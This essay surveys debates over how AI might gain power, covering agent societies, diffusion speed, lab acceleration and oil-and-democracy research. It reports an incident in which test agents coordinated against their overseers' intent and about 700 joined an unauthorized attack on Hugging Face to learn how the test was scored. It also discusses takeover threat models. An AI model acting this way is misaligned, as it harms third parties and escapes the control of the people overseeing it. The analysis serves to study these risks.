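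They also trained a small model on Countdown and rewarded it almost entirely for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent, and it began to question and contradict itself more often, although they did not reward this. In another test, they first showed small models worked examples written as either dialogues or monologues. After 40 rounds of training, a Qwen model scored about 38 percent if it had seen dialogues and 28 percent if it had seen monologues. For a Llama model, the scores were 40 and 18 percent after 150 rounds. Part of this advantage was faster learning, since a Qwen model shown no examples eventually caught up with the one shown dialogues.

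These experiments are good evidence that something about conversational reasoning helps, at least in small models on fairly simple tasks, but it is less clear that the useful part is social. Strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind, so most of the 28-point gain was specific to surprise. A model that writes "Oh!" may simply be more likely to check its work, and the altered model made nearly six more checks per puzzle. In the paper's statistical analysis, checking and similar strategies accounted for only about a fifth of the gain, but that estimate depends on how well another AI counted them.

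Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks, but they experimented only on a small model playing an arithmetic game. For the large models and the hard problems, they had only statistical associations.

### Are inner voices a society?

Kim and colleagues tested their judging model on transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed. It estimated the number of speakers well and, in debates with two speakers, attributed 82 percent of the words correctly. Because those debates did have several speakers, the test does not show whether the model would also find several people in the notes of one careful person. One person can disagree with herself, as a chess player does when she mutters "wait, that loses the queen". Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the models simulate a group or a single mind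 that imagines one.

For questions about power, the differences between a company and a reasoning model matter more than the resemblance. In a company, the sales staff know things that the engineers don't, and both can resign. The voices in a reasoning model have the same training and information, and none of them can leave or withhold its work. Disagreement among them may improve an answer, but it does not give anyone outside the model a say in what the model does.

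The experiment may even count against the claim that powerful AI must be a society of separate agents. If one model can get many of the benefits of debate by producing opposing arguments itself, separate agents are less necessary.

Research on diversity gives better support for separate agents. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that scientific breakthroughs usually come from groups whose members think differently from one another. One of its examples is the peptic ulcer. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers concentrated on stomach acid. A few kept pursuing the bacterial explanation, and in the 1980s they were proved right. If researchers had thought more alike, they might all have abandoned it.

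By the same reasoning, a thousand copies of one AI model could all abandon the right hypothesis on the same day. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much similar models gain from working together, beyond doing more at once. Even if diverse teams turn out to be much better at science, a single company could own an entire team and choose its goals.

### Agents that joined forces without permission

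Evans and colleagues suspect that policies against a single superintelligence are aimed at "a technology that may never exist". But forecasts of takeover do not require a single mind. *AI 2027* describes many copies of an AI working in parallel, and Genewein and colleagues note that one superintelligence might consist of millions of instances. The risk of takeover depends on whether the agents would restrain one another or act together.

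An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence. OpenAI was testing many AI agents on computer security tasks and intended each to work alone. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and the agents assigned to them discovered, while looking for ways to cheat, that they could leave messages for one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

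The agents soon formed an organisation that nobody had designed. One with a larger budget than most became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients delegated parts of the work to others. The agents adopted signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid disrupting one another, though conflicts still occurred. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR concluded that together they reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

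This fits Evans and colleagues' theory very well as an account of capability, since organisation made the agents more effective. It also undermines any reassurance from there being many agents. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

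This single case supports only limited conclusions. The agents had a common problem and no instruction to watch one another, and most of them ran on the same model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that a second model accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. The agents also failed in their main aim during the period that METR studied, and their activity fell sharply when many runs ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, worked within dates set by the company, and left much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. The case was far from a takeover, but it does show that agents can combine against the wishes of the people responsible for them, even when those people meant to keep them apart.

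### Groups with aims of their own

Genewein and colleagues consider what happens when such a group becomes more permanent. They draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that an organisation can itself be an agent, with beliefs and aims that differ from its members'. An entirely automated corporation could be such an agent.

Suppose three AI managers have to decide whether to build a factory. Under the company's rule, they take separate majority votes on whether demand is strong and whether a permit is likely, and they build if both votes pass.

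| | Is demand strong? | Is a permit likely? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Manager 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company builds the factory although two of its three managers think it shouldn't. Nobody has disobeyed or made a logical error. Engineers who checked each manager separately would not have predicted the decision unless they also knew the voting rule, and whoever wrote that rule had more influence over the result than any of the managers.

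Groups of AI agents might coordinate through markets, using prices and auctions that no participant fully understands. They might also be much easier to direct from the centre than groups of people. An AI chief executive could exchange large amounts of information directly with every employee. This would remove the bottleneck Ashby's general faced and the need for many layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues expect both forms to appear, depending on the situation.

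In one sense, such an organisation would fulfil Heylighen's prediction of fewer hierarchies, because it would have hardly any levels. But a chief executive who personally directs a million agents has at least as much authority as one who works through six layers of managers.

### AI systems that check one another

Evans and colleagues think a society of agents may govern itself badly, so they propose "institutional alignment", which means controlling AI through roles and rules as well as by training each system to behave. A courtroom works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. Similarly, a labour department's AI could check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could test whether the government's risk assessments were constitutional. People would remain part of these institutions. Evans and colleagues warn that without AI of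 their own, financial regulators would rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate collusion between AI trading systems.

Evans and colleagues are right that a regulator needs tools comparable to those of the companies it regulates. But several AI auditors provide less protection if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three auditors misses one violation in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same violation one time in a thousand (0.1³). If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, all three may miss it one time in ten, and the second and third auditors add nothing. The July incident suggests that agents built on the same model may also prefer to help one another. Evans and colleagues want the systems to have distinct values, which might prevent this, but the incident did not test agents with opposing roles.

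They compare their proposal with the American system of checks and balances, which relied on officials' ambition as well as their written roles. James Madison expected officials to defend their own branch because they did not want to lose power to another. An AI auditor has no such motive unless somebody gives it one, and forecasters of AI takeover fear an AI that guards its own authority. Its designers would have to make it resist the company it audits but let public officials overrule or replace it.

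## How fast capability becomes power

Public officials have a better chance of keeping their authority over AI if it gains influence slowly. Over several decades, courts, regulators and employers can find out what goes wrong and change the rules, but in a few months they could do little more than react. Many who hold a systemic view expect AI to take decades to gain influence, while forecasters of takeover expect a few years at most. The two groups disagree partly about how capable AI will become, and even more about what has to happen before capability gives anyone power.

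### A speed limit at every stage

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for a slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They mean that something slows down every stage between a new AI method and a change in society. Narayanan's talk on the essay also gives each stage its own measure:

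| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | A code editor with built-in AI | Trials with working professionals | AI can do a task, but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys of users | Learning to use it, and safety |
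| Adaptation | Highly personalised products | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and social norms |

Success at one stage can therefore be a poor guide to the next. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had scored well partly by picking out patients whose doctors had recognised the infection.

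Practice in the real world is also slow. The program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which in turn improved the software. But they needed more than two decades, because mistakes on the road can kill people, so companies could expand their trials only gradually.

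### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that writers on superintelligence confuse power with intelligence. Modern people can do far more than their distant ancestors with much the same brains, because they have better tools and more knowledge. AI is another such tool, so it should be compared with people who use AI. They doubt that AI will be far ahead of those people in most kinds of work. Chess is an exception because speed of calculation matters so much.

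People who forecast an AI takeover generally assume that a very capable AI will gain power, so they focus on giving it safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising, but think people can limit the power it brings by controlling how AI is used. A company might let an AI agent order supplies, for example, but only from approved firms and only up to $5,000 a day. Other software would stop the agent if its orders became unusual, and staff could cancel an order before delivery. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every order. They think the person would end up approving orders without checking them, or the company would lose business to rivals that skipped this step.

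Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to reward this kind of control, whereas according to the theory of gradual disempowerment, competition will erode it. Their best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious of the main American companies, also became the most successful. Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a car crash is public and easy to blame on somebody. Companies have less reason to avoid harm that is gradual or falls on outsiders, and Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to deal with such cases. Their analysis excludes military AI, where capability might turn into power most directly.

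*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether "normal" is the right word for a future in which many people's jobs consist of supervising AI. People moved into mental work when machines took over physical labour, but it is much less obvious where they would go if machines took over mental work too.

### Attackers do not have to wait

Slow diffusion offers little protection against criminals. An office that adopts AI may have to retrain staff and rewrite procedures, but a hacker just needs the model. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is a normal technology. Thompson agreed with them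 that AI would change the labour market slowly, but thought its dangers justified extraordinary measures, including stopping companies from selling some products.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider a government measure more extraordinary the more it restricts an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm, burdens companies rather than the people who misuse their products, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They compare such measures to the control of nuclear weapons, which took a treaty, an international inspectorate and decades of diplomacy. That system worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that rivals can match the best models within months. A government that insisted on keeping AI capabilities scarce would therefore have to restrict downloadable models, published research and perhaps the movement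 of researchers.

They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks wherever they come from. They cite as a precedent the fuzzer, a program that feeds other software random input until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no person could, and anyone can download one, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who test their own software first. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their customers' orders to help prevent biological attacks.

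This argument has a weakness that follows from Kapoor and Narayanan's own theory. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies would have to adopt new defences through the same slow process that delays every other use of AI, while attackers skip it. If the best models are only a few months ahead of what anyone can download, most hospitals will not be ready in time. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition will not be smooth, and that the American government is bad at the patient coordination that resilience requires. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders a head start. They therefore disagree with Thompson partly about how much governments can achieve in those few months.

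### What laboratories can skip

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, replies that the project's *AI 2027* scenario needs only AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI quickly. A cautious hospital can delay using AI for twenty years without slowing research at an AI company. AI companies face little regulation, know their own models well and can use each new one immediately.

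The AI Futures Project also argued that the boldest users, rather than the most careful, set the pace. Very few hospitals used advanced AI to predict sepsis, but in one survey 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, often without involving their hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion". In another survey of doctors, only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. Estimates of how quickly AI is spreading depend a good deal on whether researchers count the people who have tried it or measure what they do with it.

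A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice. Self-driving cars took two decades, partly because they learned much less than a person does from each mile, and the AI Futures Project expects machines to improve at this. That is a fair reply, but faster learning would remove only part of the delay. Officials license a teenager after a short test because they have seen millions of other teenagers drive. They would have no such record for a new kind of machine, however fast it learned.

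AI workers might shorten other delays as well, by writing the software that connects an AI system to old databases or by training the staff. How much this helps depends on which delays remain. Suppose a new diagnostic system would normally take ten years to reach most hospitals:

| Part of the process | Without AI workers | With AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and connecting software | 2 years | 0.2 years |
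| Training staff and reorganising work | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| Clinical trials and approval | 5 years | 5 years |
| Total | 10 years | 6.7 years |

AI workers do the first part ten times as fast and the second twice as fast, but the whole process takes only a third less time. Even if they did both parts instantly, five years would remain. Researchers would spend some of that time waiting to see whether patients recover. Red tape would take up some of the rest, and the AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligence could influence officials to cut it. Its case for rapid change outside the laboratory therefore depends partly on persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

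### What both camps agree on

The two teams met several times in 2025 to work out where they differed. At a workshop in July, some members spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the next few years and didn't find one. The meetings led to a joint statement in November, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement.

Both teams use "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. They think AI will be a normal technology until then. They expect that when AI takes over one task, people will usually move to another, and that when it speeds up one part of research, another part will slow overall progress. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.

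The AI Futures Project thinks companies could build strong AGI largely by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think instead that a system can acquire such general ability only through long experience in the outside world, which would limit how fast AI advances. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

Both teams want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. They think nobody knows how to make AI reliably behave as intended, so people should not let current AI run critical systems. They also agree that rapid AI progress inside one company would be dangerous if the company kept it secret.

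Both teams, including the one known for expecting capability early, thought that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts, AI did so in May 2026 by disproving Erdős's conjecture. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, mentions another problem that AI helped to settle after 87 years. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion.)

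### Electric motors and office workers

Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electric motors still supplied under 5 percent of factory driving capacity in 1899. According to Paul David, they took roughly another twenty years to reach half. Narayanan and Kapoor cite David's finding that nearly 40 years passed before electricity had much effect on productivity statistics. Steam took even longer. An IMF article (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt improved the steam engine. Industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity by much.

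Four years after the release of ChatGPT, AI has spread widely but not deeply. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is rising gradually and is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, no more than before.

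AI therefore reached its first users much faster than the motor did, but the figures measure different things. David's figures show how much of the machinery ran on electricity, whereas a business counts as using AI even if only one employee drafts letters with it. These surveys do not measure the share of a firm's work that AI does, which would be a closer comparison. The flat profit figure fits the idea that firms have to reorganise before they gain much, as factories did when they gave each machine its own motor.

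This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of ordinary firms. It is much weaker evidence against those who forecast a takeover, because they also expect adoption to be gradual until strong AGI arrives. The surveys also don't show how quickly firms would adopt an AI that could learn a job from its colleagues, as a new employee does, because no firm has yet had the chance to adopt one.

### Fast progress inside the laboratories

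The most widely cited evidence of rapid progress is METR's measure of "time horizons". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often an AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, estimated by fitting a curve to the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a time horizon of 27 hours for the best public models on a new and harder set of tasks, and finds that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so by November 2027 AI would complete half of all tasks that take a person 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

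The measure has known problems. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's estimate of 12 hours for one model in early 2026 had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objected that the tasks are unlike most jobs because software scores the answers, the AI does not have to deal with other people, and mistakes seldom have consequences. METR itself listed these differences, and the newer tasks address only some of them.

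AI companies have begun to publish figures on real work, which show shorter horizons but the same direction. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often its agents finished research tasks by themselves:

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at just under half of the tasks in the first row, so their time horizon for OpenAI's own research was probably around two to three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for users. OpenAI says people remain central to its research.

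The gap looks larger under a stricter standard of 80 percent reliability. Naam calculated that agents could meet it only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, when forecasts based on benchmarks implied tasks 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the difference arises because the people METR timed were generally skilled programmers, while an expert who already knows a particular system can be up to ten times as fast.

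At Anthropic, AI mostly helps researchers and seldom replaces them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a report on METR's investigation of the company. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these guesses very little weight and estimated that the company as a whole had only doubled its speed. This suggests that even an AI laboratory has bottlenecks. A faster programmer, for example, may spend more time waiting for experiments to finish. Still, a company that doubles its rate of progress in a year is getting far more from AI than the typical firm in McKinsey's survey, which is good evidence for the AI Futures Project's claim that laboratories can move much faster than the rest of the economy.

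The cause of the doubling is harder to establish. METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve it by adding computing power more quickly. Naam, however, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration visible from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so readers cannot easily judge between the two explanations.

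Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra also thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, though nobody has yet shown that it will. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 view that researchers were nowhere near automating AI research now looks too confident. They did say that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself.

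### A prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction that researchers can check with numbers. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple software. They reasoned that good human forecasters are already close to the "irreducible error", the uncertainty that nobody can remove.

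The Brier score shows how little room an AI may have to forecast better than a good human. It is the square of the difference between a forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance given everything anyone can find out. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and scores 0.21 on average (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). A good human who says 60 percent averages 0.22, so even the most capable AI can improve on that by only 0.01.

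The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. An AI that read far more than people can might discover that half of these "70 percent" events really had a 95 percent chance and the other half 45 percent. A perfect forecaster with that knowledge would have an average error of about 0.15, which would leave plenty of room to improve on the best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better data can lower the error, but they expect teams of people to improve too, because they would have the same data and tools, including AI.

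In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the contest before. This counts against any claim that AI cannot beat most good human forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about trained teams, and luck may have helped the winner of this one contest.

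The other test is closer to what they had in mind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points.

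Narayanan and Kapoor can say that AI caught up with people and stopped, as expected if both are near the limit. The AI Futures Project can say that AI was rising quickly and happened to be level with people when Metaculus compared them. A tie fits both accounts. The results from spring to summer slightly favour Narayanan and Kapoor, because AI that kept gaining 20 points a year would have been several points ahead by August. But one season is too short to tell, especially with a margin this small. If AI stays level with the professionals for another two or three years while it improves at other things, the case for a limit will be strong. If it pulls well ahead of teams that also use AI, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction will have failed.

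Even a clear win would be evidence of capability, not power. A superb forecaster gains power only if someone acts on the forecasts or the forecaster has money to bet on them.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Having some of the most capable AI in the world gave Anthropic little authority when the US government intervened in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it did not restore until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode. The department could not have built either model, but Anthropic complied because its offices, staff and bank accounts were within reach of American law.

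The month before, Kapoor and Narayanan had warned against measures like this, which rely on the executive's own authority instead of new legislation. That same June, an executive order had called for a voluntary testing system and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the analysis in Lawfare concluded that the government now had a licensing system in practice. The episode supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that capability and power are separate, and their fear that governments will respond to capable AI by taking more power for themselves.

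The order is weaker evidence about more capable systems, because it tested whether Anthropic would obey, not whether its models would. Forecasters of takeover worry about an AI that has already copied itself elsewhere, or that has won the trust of the officials who would have to sign such an order. A month later, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did ignore the limits their company had set. They were taking part in a test, so the attack did not depend on any customer adopting them. This fits badly with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise mainly when people put AI to use. The agents gained unauthorized access to computers, but no lasting power over anyone.

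Taking a model off the market also does not by itself stop its maker from using it for research, the activity that matters most in *AI 2027*. And the government could not have withdrawn a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

How much disruption such an order causes depends on how many people rely on the technology. An American government that cut off the electricity supply in 1889 would have stopped very few factories, but by 1929 it would have stopped most of them. Customers managed without Anthropic's best models for nineteen days in 2026, but if hospitals and government offices come to depend on such models, officials may hesitate to withdraw one even if it has never disobeyed an instruction.

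## Whether rulers still answer to people whose labour they do not need

Citizens have influence over their government partly because it needs their taxes, work and military service, according to Kulveit and colleagues. As a government relies more on AI, it may need its citizens less, which could weaken that influence. People who forecast an AI takeover spend little time on this argument because a superintelligent AI could overpower both rulers and citizens.

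Being needed might help people win a say in government, and it might also help them keep it. These are separate claims, and the second should matter most to citizens of existing democracies, who already have a say.

If the argument is right, autocrats with plenty of money from sources other than taxes, such as oil, should be less likely to accept democracy, and democracies should become less responsive when they stop needing soldiers or taxpayers. Evidence that people the state could do without keep as much influence as everybody else would count against it. Pensioners are an awkward case because most no longer work and none will have to fight, yet politicians in rich democracies are very reluctant to cut their pensions. Their votes seem to be enough to protect them. But pensioners live among younger people whom the state does need and who expect to draw pensions themselves one day, so they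 don't show what would happen if the state needed hardly anybody.

### Oil money and democracy

Political scientists have tested the argument mostly on rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and depend little on taxing their citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ross controlled for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

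Oil predicted less democracy. A country that relied on it as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did in the 1990s would lose about 1.5 points on its democracy score. Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the income goes to them rather than to the state. The effect was much larger in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people began to export $10 billion of oil a year, its score would fall by 0.93 if its income per person had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

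Ross then looked for the reason oil appears to harm democracy. If it does so by letting governments keep taxes low, its apparent effect should shrink once the calculation includes taxes. Including taxes reduced the effect by 17 percent, including government spending reduced it by 7 percent, and including military spending reduced it by 6 percent, so most of it remained unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom Ross quotes, doubted that the link existed in that region, because heavy taxes there had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

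A comparison between countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he controlled for each country's fixed characteristics. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected mainly to comparing countries with each other. They instead followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of the 53 resource-reliant countries they graphed. It tended to rise in 19 and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. Haber and Menaldo concluded that resources do not promote authoritarian rule and might even help democracy.

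Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that this was like testing a drug without a control group. The oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratised much more. Countries also produced very little oil for most of the two centuries that Haber and Menaldo studied. No country produced $100 worth per person in a year until 1918, and foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s. Governments then nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to accept worse terms. One estimate that Andersen and Ross cite puts the governments' share of profits at 50 percent in the early 1960s and 98 percent by 1974.

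Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's own data and found that countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. When only countries producing at least $500 worth of oil per person counted as oil producers, the difference was fivefold.

The reply is convincing about the timing, but Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. It is the obvious candidate, since rulers cannot spend money that a foreign company keeps. The effect is also modest. They estimate that oil explains about 3 percent of the variation in oil producers' democracy scores after 1984, so whether a country becomes democratic depends heavily on other factors.

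Some researchers doubt that oil and autocracy go together worldwide. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports a finding by the political scientist Thad Dunning that dictatorships in Latin America were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the apparent pattern to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa. In an earlier article, *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2020), they argued that oil helped some small Arabian monarchies survive as independent states, while larger neighbours absorbed similar territories without oil. The survivors appear in the statistics as oil-rich autocracies, but the territories that would have made a fair comparison are missing.

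### What happens when the oil declines

If oil income protects autocrats, losing it should weaken them. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. They compared each country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, with the general trend among these countries.

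| Countries | Number | Rise in score 15 years after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 9 points |
| Production peaked before 1980 | 14 | 8 points (could be chance) |
| Production peaked after 1980 | 22 | 13 points |
| Peaked after 1980, smaller producers | 16 | 14 points |
| Peaked after 1980, larger producers | 6 | 20 points |

The order of events also fits the theory. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak, and over the following years protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Democracy scores had not been rising faster than the trend before the peak, which makes it less likely that they would have risen anyway.

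But the groups are small, and the difference between larger and smaller producers could be chance. The result also looks weaker when the countries that peaked after 1980 are compared with countries that never had much oil. They had been falling behind those countries before the peak, and afterwards they only stopped falling further behind.

### Democracies that found oil

*The Political Resource Curse*, by Wiens, Poast and Clark, is the most relevant study for people who already live in a democracy. It covers 166 countries between 1816 and 2006 and estimates the effect of resource income separately for autocracies and democracies. Suppose resources make up 5 percent of an autocracy's economy and it has a 5 percent chance of being a democracy next year. If its dependence on resources doubled, that chance would fall to 3.8 percent. In democracies, a similar increase had no measurable effect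 on whether democracy survived.

Wiens and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of events. Norway, Britain, Canada and the United States had parliaments, courts and a free press before oil became important, so voters could watch how the government spent the oil money. Autocrats in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia received oil money before any such institutions could restrain them.

This is the best evidence that democracies could survive a loss of dependence on their citizens, but it covers only a limited range. The countries in the study that depended most on resources were all autocracies, and Norway was in the group with fairly low dependence. The study's classification also counts a country as a democracy only once a government has lost an election and left office. That excluded Botswana, where mineral exports were worth 35 percent of the economy in 1995. Botswana has held regular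 elections since 1966, and in 2024 the party that had always governed lost and handed over power. In oil-rich Venezuela, however, democracy lasted about forty years before the country's presidents dismantled it.

### The threat of revolution

People can also influence rulers because rulers fear them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that wealthy elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer men the vote to prevent revolution, even though they knew these men might use it to raise taxes on the rich. They argued that nobody would have believed a promise to redistribute wealth if the elites had kept the vote to themselves.

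Suppose a revolution would be worth 40 to each poor family, after allowing for the destruction. The elite offers each family 10 a year for ten years, 100 in total, but has to keep its promise only in years when revolution threatens. If revolution threatens this year and has a one in five chance of threatening in each of the next nine, a family can expect 10 + 9 × 2 = 28, so it would do better to revolt. If the poor gain the right to vote, they can set taxes themselves even in quiet years, which makes the full 100 believable. If revolution threatened in four years out of five, a family could expect 10 + 9 × 8 = 82 even without the vote, and the elite could keep its monopoly on power. Acemoglu and Robinson used this reasoning to explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, introduced social insurance long before full democracy.

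Their historical evidence was mostly that reforms in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden followed periods of unrest. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested the idea more closely in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). In 1830, English farm labourers rioted across the countryside, burning barns and smashing threshing machines. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 constituencies and compared the counts with the results of the 1831 election, in which the main issue was whether to reform Parliament. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform.

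Machines were taking over threshing, the labourers' main winter work. Farmers therefore needed these men less, but the men could still frighten voters. The labourers themselves gained little. The courts hanged 19 rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to the middle class, and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884. Still, the study shows that people can influence politics even as their labour loses value, provided the state cannot easily suppress them. If AI replaced workers but not police and soldiers, this source of influence would remain.

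### Armies and schools

States have not always needed large numbers of soldiers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage examined the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that armies grew much larger in the nineteenth century, once railways could carry and supply them. In the late twentieth century, missiles and other precise weapons made large armies less useful, and armies shrank. The French Revolution made little difference to the share of the population that served, although historians often credit it with inventing the mass army.

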